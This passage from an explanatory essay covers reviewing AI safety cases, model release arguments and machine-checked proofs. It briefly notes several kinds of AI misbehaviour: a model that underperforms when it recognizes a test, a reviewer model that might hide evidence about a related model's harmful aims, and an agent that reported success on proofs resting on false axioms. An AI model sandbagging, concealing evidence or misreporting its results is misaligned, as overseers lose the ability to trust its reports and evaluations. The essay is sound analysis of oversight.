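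One author rated every review from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best when given step-by-step instructions and a worked example, averaging 1.95. With step-by-step instructions, the models' attempts to defeat the arguments scored between 1.1 and 1.7 for informativeness but worse for usefulness, between 2.7 and 3.55, so a review can look thorough without helping the person who has to improve the safety case.

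In the infusion pump's safety case, for example, two claims mistakenly had the same label, G3: that the design prevents the pump from giving too much of the drug, and that it prevents the pump from giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim had no support. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither had any, although the second had both sub-claims and evidence. Models also missed some unsupported claims and flagged references to outside documents they had not been given as problems.

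The models also rated the safety cases, and they barely agreed with one another. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of the twelve comparisons. Kappa can be low simply because most ratings are similar, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. That may apply here, since the models' average ratings were all fairly close to 3. Even so, a single model's score out of five is clearly weak evidence of a safety case's quality.

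The study can't provide a detection rate, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in the four cases. To measure a detection rate, a developer would have to plant errors, as in the experiments with human and AI reviewers described earlier.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate a narrower task, grading the 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written. The two human reviewers had often disagreed. For the cruise control system, they gave the same rating to the "why" part of 42 of the 75 defeaters (56%), when chance would have produced about 57%. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a small classifier mainly on defeaters the reviewers agreed on, tested it almost entirely on those they disagreed on, and report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 is a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1).

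That score is much less impressive than it sounds, because it appears to count a grade as correct if it matches either reviewer's. The classifier gave the top mark to 40 of the 42 cruise-control reasons in its test. The published distributions and agreement figures imply that both reviewers withheld the top mark from only two of the 42, so a program that always gave the top mark would have matched at least one reviewer in 40 cases, or 95%.

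When Rohlinger and colleagues compared the classifier with each reviewer separately, its agreement on those reasons was close to chance, with kappas of −0.09 and 0.10. They call this an improvement on the two humans, who had a kappa of −0.50 with each other on the same items. But the items were selected largely because the humans disagreed about them, so a low kappa between the humans was inevitable. Before trusting any automatic grader, it is worth checking how well a program that gives every item the same mark would do.

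### The release example

Suppose a company writes, "This model is safe to release because it scored below the danger threshold on these tests." The tests are 50 cybersecurity tasks, and the threshold is solving 20% of them. The model solved 6, or 12%. Even if the arithmetic is right, the argument depends on four unstated assumptions.

| Hidden assumption | Evidence that would support it | Possible defeater |
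|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the ways in which people could do serious harm with the model | A list of scenarios written before the tests, with tasks for each | A serious scenario with no task, such as help with an attack that takes weeks |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Repeated attempts, good tools, and experts who tried to raise the score | An outside team gets a much higher score, or the model does worse when it recognizes a test |
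| The company tested the model that it will release | Matching version numbers, tools and settings, and a repeat of some tests on the final product | Further training after the tests, or new tools |
| Scores below the threshold mean a low risk of harm | A study of what people can do with and without a model at that level | People with a model below the threshold do far better than people without it |

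The model could also have scored this low by chance. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would solve 6 or fewer of the 50 tasks about 10% of the time, so the result is only moderate evidence that the model is below the threshold, even for these tasks.

The second assumption can greatly change the result. If the model has a 12% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, it would solve a given task at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. Retrying would not help if the model always solved the same six tasks and never the others. The company can find out which case is closer to the truth by running each task many times, and should do so if real attackers could retry.

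The third assumption needs checking because mistakes do happen. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, because one item had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Safeguards can also differ between tests and use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that would contradict any claim that such filters cover all use of a company's models. Somebody has to check that the safeguard is present wherever the argument relies on it, as with the Nimrod's fire suppression system.

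The fourth assumption is the hardest to support, because a threshold can be a round number that nobody has connected to harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. The missing argument would have to explain why a model that fails these particular tests could not help with an attack in some other way.

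Doubts about the assumptions also add up. A reviewer who is 90% confident in each of the four can't be 90% confident in the conclusion. The probability that all four hold is about 66% if they are independent, and 60% in the worst case.

A better claim would be narrower: "With the listed tools and filters, this version gives people without expert training no significant help with the five kinds of attack we tested." The company could also promise to repeat the tests after any change to the model. This claim is less reassuring than the original, but a reviewer can work out what evidence it needs.

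### Risk reports from AI developers

The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published safety case templates for AI systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, argue that this work relies too heavily on tests at the time of release. When engineers argue that an aircraft is safe, they cite design decisions made years earlier to reduce particular risks, as well as the lack of crashes in testing.

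For an AI model, such decisions might include what to leave out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues accept that the tests are valuable but warn that a safety case written after all the important decisions have been made can become "paper safety", a term also used in the Nimrod inquiry. Their criticism applies to the release example, in which the company offers no evidence about how it built the model.

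Anthropic calls its documents risk reports because they describe the existing risk without arguing that it is below a level set in advance. Haddon-Cave had similarly recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that British defence authorities later considered risk cases and rejected them. The name matters less than whether someone outside the team can challenge the argument.

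Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, check a safety argument of this kind. In its pilot report of summer 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. METR (2025) reviewed drafts of the report. According to METR's full review (2025), the reviewers also saw an unredacted internal critique by an Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. Their questions revealed that people inside Anthropic had misunderstood one another about whether training might lead a model to leave harmful plans out of its written reasoning. A reviewer who had seen only the finished report would probably have missed this misunderstanding.

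The reviews continued, and METR (2026) found that the evidence in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was generally clear. METR (2026) then examined Anthropic's argument that the model poses very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. But outside review is not automatic, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not.

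Anthropic asked one of its own models to review a draft of that report. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, and looked for anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted unnecessarily. Claude began the 24-minute review by stating its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment.

A model can compare a draft with thousands of internal messages, which no outside reviewer has time to read, and a person can then check each discrepancy it finds. The model's approval of the draft is much weaker evidence, because it may share blind spots with the models the report describes. If one of those models did have harmful aims, a closely related reviewer might also have a reason to hide the evidence, and disclosing this conflict of interest does not remove it.

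Models also help with the research behind these reports. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for that model's own evaluations. Safety research done this way could look right but be wrong, even if the model has no bad intentions. Suppose an agent writes a scoring program for the 50 cybersecurity tasks that marks correct answers as failures if they contain an extra line. The code runs, the charts look professional, and the low score is reassuring, so nobody looks for an error.

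The team can catch this error by running a known correct solution for each task through the scoring program before scoring the model, and confirming that each one passes. People should write or at least check those solutions, instead of relying on the agent that wrote the program. The team should also investigate reassuring results as carefully as alarming ones, by reading the transcripts of some tasks that the model supposedly failed.

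### Which lessons from protocol proofs apply

Several of the checks for security proofs work for safety cases with little change. A program can list every piece of evidence that lacks a source, just as it can list every admitted step in a proof. It can also confirm that the model's version number is the same in the test log and in the released product. A reviewer learns little from the number of documents in a safety case if none of them deals with the main hazard, just as a reviewer learns little from the share of proved lemmas if the theorem's final step is missing.

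A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody listed, whereas a security proof covers every adversary that fits the threat model, including those with strategies nobody has thought of. More test reports can't make up for a missing hazard, so a reviewer should talk to the people who use and repair the system, and read records of past accidents, before studying the argument in detail.

Every inference in a safety case adds some doubt, so a short argument with strong evidence is usually better than a long one. Length doesn't make a valid proof less reliable, provided that a verifier has checked every step. And while one counterexample refutes a theorem, an objection to a safety case (a defeater) may only make a claim less likely, and experts can reasonably disagree about how much.

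Evidence, unlike a proof, can go out of date, so the author of a safety case should state in advance which events will reopen the case. In November 2004, a hot-air duct connected to the cross-feed duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. A rule requiring engineers to reassess related hazards after any such failure would have made them reexamine hazard H73 almost two years before the fire on XV230.

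## Deciding how far to rely on the argument

Some chance of a serious flaw remains after all these checks. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how people will use the argument, because a mistake in a research note does far less harm than one in a payment network.

### What each approval is worth

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of the arguments a team receives have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer catches 70% of those and approves every sound one. Of 1,000 arguments, 300 are flawed. The reviewer approves 90 of these and all 700 sound ones, so 90 of the 790 approved arguments, or about 11%, are flawed.

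A second approval may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on which flaws the second reviewer misses.

| Who has approved the argument | Flawed arguments approved | Chance that an approved argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 300 | 30% |
| One reviewer | 90 | 11.4% |
| Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated | 27 | 3.7% |
| Two reviewers, the second catching a third of what the first missed | 60 | 7.9% |
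| Two reviewers with the same blind spots | 90 | 11.4% |

Real reviewers tend to miss some of the same problems, as Kohli's nine models did, so a team should not assume the 3.7% figure applies without evidence that its reviewers fail in different ways.

For independent reviewers, the calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of flawed arguments divided by the number of sound ones. Each approval multiplies the odds by the share of flaws that a reviewer misses:

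odds after n approvals = (300/700) · 0.3^n

Five independent approvals would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.1%. The starting share of flawed arguments matters just as much. If it were only 5%, a single approval would leave a chance of about 1.6%, which is lower than the chance after two independent approvals in the table. A team can estimate its starting share by counting how many earlier arguments of the same kind turned out to be wrong.

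The remaining doubt also has several sources. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 4% chance of a fault in the proof, 3% in the formal statement, 5% in the match between model and product, and 1% in the assumptions. The chance of at least one fault is at most 13%. An audited machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the 4% but leaves the other 9%. Checking the proof with another kernel would then reduce the doubt very little, and the team should spend its time comparing the model with the product.

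### Proofs that nobody understands

Some people doubt that we should rely heavily on a machine-checked proof that nobody understands. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* that formal verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They thought that people come to believe a theorem because many others read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. Nobody does this with a long mechanical verification. They added that real programs keep changing and are hard to specify.

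In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate this case in response to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. They object to machine-checked proofs on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the specification problem with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. The formula fails for a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out a definition of "polyhedron" that excludes such shapes. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a model will choose a bad definition and then correctly prove the wrong theorem.

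This can happen, but Euler's formula is an odd example. A human made the original argument, and its readers took decades to sort out the definition. A proof assistant would have required a definition at the start and could not have accepted a proof that covered the picture frame.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) provides better evidence for the objection. It measures the Lean code for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The files that state the theorems are only 0.26% of the size of the proofs, so there is little to read. But they contain 218 custom definitions instead of Mathlib's, and an expert has to compare each one with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records describe the work as reviewed by agents.

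One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about infinite groups. Within a day, someone claimed in a critique that the groups in the counterexample don't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Others disputed this, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. But Kallel and El Louadi also report that the Lean statement includes this condition with its standard definition. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups in the code meet it, and specialists only need to check the other definitions.

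Few people can do these audits. OpenAI reported spending under $2,000 on computing per problem, so $1 million would pay for at least 500 such results. If the specialists in a field could spare 200 hours a month and each audit took 20 hours, they could audit ten results a month, and 500 would take them more than four years.

DeMillo and Lipton object that someone has to check the checker, because every Lean proof depends on a trusted base. They rightly criticize Lean's home page for promising "absolute correctness". They also say that one has to trust the language model's reasoning, but the kernel's check makes that trust unnecessary.

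DeMillo and Lipton's main evidence is the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They say independent checkers missed it because the checkers shared blind spots with the kernel. This is true of lean4lean, but nanoda's bug was unrelated. They also warn that one false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. That is correct, but once the kernel's bug is fixed, anyone can rerun the old proofs and see which ones fail.

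A person's acceptance of an argument is much harder to recheck. Fukui (2026) recalls in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found an error in a key lemma of one of his important papers years after publishing it. Voevodsky concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

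The objection about utility is that a correct but unreadable proof only establishes that the theorem is true. People can't learn a technique from it or use it to solve another problem. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares instead about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. For software, Kleppmann (2025) imagines in *Prediction* that people will stop reading AI-written code that comes with a proof, just as they don't read compiler-generated machine code, but says that writing the specification will still take expertise.

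Which view is right depends on what people want from the proof. A team installing a verified library mostly needs to know whether the theorem is true, while a team changing the protocol needs to know why each step is there. The designer of HMQV learned this after removing a step. This need is somewhat smaller when automated proofs take little effort, because the team can try to prove the changed version before using it.

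The Kepler conjecture shows the strengths and limits of both methods. It says that equal spheres can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain and could not check all the computations. Hales's team completed a machine-checked proof in 2014. In 2017 a reader named Scharf then pointed out a weakness in the formal statement, which bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by

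π/√18 + c/r

The statement allows a different constant c for each packing, although the intended version has a single c for all of them. Both versions give the classical limit for each packing as r grows, but only the intended one gives a single ball size beyond which the bound is close for every packing. It took a human reader to notice the order of the quantifiers, even though the machine had settled what the referees could not.

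DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers would "always report FAILED". Their paper appeared shortly before Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), DeMillo compares that quick certification with the number theorist Brian Conrad's months-long, unfinished review of a 940-page human proof by Alessandro Masullo. DeMillo prefers the slower process because it examines the ideas. But Conrad could not yet say whether Masullo's method works, so his review did not help anyone who needed to know whether the hypothesis is true.

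DeMillo adds that critics found intermediate definitions in the Lean proof that are vacuous, meaning they have no content. Such a definition may make a lemma useless, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

On his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that people have to test AI-written code before they rely on it. He rejects both the idea that a paper with Lean code is definitely correct and the idea that passing Lean's checks means very little. He notes that nobody has yet finished these tests for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, though he has no reason to expect failures. CryptoProver's first campaign supports his caution, since the agent reported success on proofs that rested on false axioms.

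Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, with Lean as a mechanized skeptic. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

He is right about nearly everyone who accepts such a proof, including most people who compile it, since they rely on others for the definitions. But an appeal to authority can be a good basis for a decision if the authority has a good record and other people can repeat its checks. Engineers already rely on authority when they choose a cipher because NIST has standardized it. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) replies to the complaint that nobody can check the Riemann proof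 by pointing out that formal systems exist to separate validity from understanding. Sutherland's public logs let other people repeat the checks without understanding the proof.

Fukui agrees with the 1979 paper that accepting a proof is a social process, but argues that people now need to agree on the formal statement, the library of definitions and a small kernel, and work out afterwards why the theorem is true. A team can therefore rely on an audited proof that nobody understands, but only for the exact claim it proves.

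### Rules for AI-written arguments

DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, with someone there who can explain it and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance doesn't show that a result is correct. Conferences and archives have begun to adopt rules with a similar purpose.

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes four changes, which the organizers call experiments:

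- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Authors must give their names, so that they stand behind their work.
- The organizers will publish every submission.
- Authors must supply a video, because the conference wants speakers who understand their results.

Publishing the submissions also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.

Cryptographers discussed the same problem a year earlier. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the field's main preprint archive. The minutes of its October 2025 board meeting record that editors had rejected half of the latest round of submissions because AI had produced them (IACR, 2025). The board considered mandatory disclosure, endorsements from established researchers and a separate section for AI-written papers. It adopted no detailed rules at that meeting but concluded that its policy should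 require human accountability. It also noted that rules about a paper's quality are easier to enforce than rules about its origin, since AI use is hard to detect and harder to prove.

Other venues have written rules:

- PoPETs, which publishes research on privacy technology, requires authors to disclose AI use to reviewers and readers. It treats fabricated content as research misconduct, whoever or whatever produced it.
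- ICLR, a machine-learning conference, may reject a paper without review if a model has introduced a substantial falsehood.
- arXiv, the largest preprint server, can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked model output, such as citations of papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). It has also limited authors to two papers a month, after receiving 40,000 in September, as Antipov (2026) reports.
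- QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from a conference on quantum information, lets reviewers use AI if they say so, read the paper themselves and verify any AI analysis they rely on.

A disclosure of AI use is most useful when it is specific. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures. It opens with Kretschmer's own, which names the model and lists what he used it for. ICLR's sample disclosure also says which tasks the authors did without AI and how they checked the model's output. For a security proof, a reviewer would most want to know who wrote the formal statement and whether a person has read it.

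None of these rules establishes that a proof is correct. An author can accept responsibility for a proof without having found its errors, and a paper can be public for years before anyone notices a gap, as happened with Dilithium. Standards bodies also rely on long public reviews to catch flaws, but HAWK went through two rounds of review before Claude found the better attack.

Asking for a formal proof tests the argument itself. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer correctly suspected an error but could not say where it was. The reviewer declined to search the long manuscript for it, and advised Fukui to formalize the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents and publish the result before submitting the paper anywhere. Lean accepted most of the argument. To formalize the last step, Fukui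 had to state a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he realized that he had no proof of it.

### Study, trial and deployment

The cost of a failure determines how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a failure would cost $10,000 in a small trial and $10 million after full deployment. With the reviewers assumed earlier, a second independent review lowers the chance of a flaw by 7.7 percentage points. If every flaw led to a failure, that review would save an average of $770 in the trial and $770,000 in deployment, so a $20,000 review would be worthwhile only before full deployment. A second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first would save nothing in either case. These figures overstate the savings, since many flaws in published proofs never led to an attack.

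How far a team can rely on an argument also depends on whether it can undo a mistake. The team can replace a faulty signature scheme and issue new keys, although it may have to investigate earlier signatures. But it can't take back encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded, and the adversary can read them if the encryption fails in ten years. The security proof therefore needs stronger support if the encryption protects medical records than if it protects login codes that expire after a minute.

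The table suggests a minimum for each level of reliance.

| Level | When it is suitable | What the team should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Further study | Nobody acts on the result yet | A clear claim, a named person responsible for it, and a list of known gaps |
| Trial | A failure would be cheap and the team can undo it | Reviews by different methods, and a tested way to return to the old system |
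| Deployment | A failure would be costly or permanent | An audited proof or a well-supported safety case, a comparison with the product, and outside review |

People can study a proof usefully even if it is too long to read in full. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, suggests isolating manageable pieces of a machine-made proof and deriving or checking them with familiar methods. Five mathematicians did something similar in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. On the day of the announcement, they posted a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves.

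In a trial, the team keeps an alternative in place. Many web browsers, for example, combine ML-KEM with an older key-exchange method, so an adversary has to break both to read the traffic. If the argument for the new method is wrong, users are no worse off than before. The team also has to keep the trial small. Cryspen described libcrux as a pre-release library, but a fault in Cryspen's code still caused decryption failures in Signal.

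Before deployment, the team should write down which version and claim it is relying on, what doubts remain, and which events will make it reconsider. Those events should include any new attack on an assumption, even one that doesn't yet threaten the product. NIST and outside cryptographers reassessed the standards in this way after the lattice results.

Decisions also become harder to reverse with each level. HAWK's designers could withdraw it because it was still a candidate. OCB2 was already an international standard, so anyone who had built it into a product had to find a replacement.
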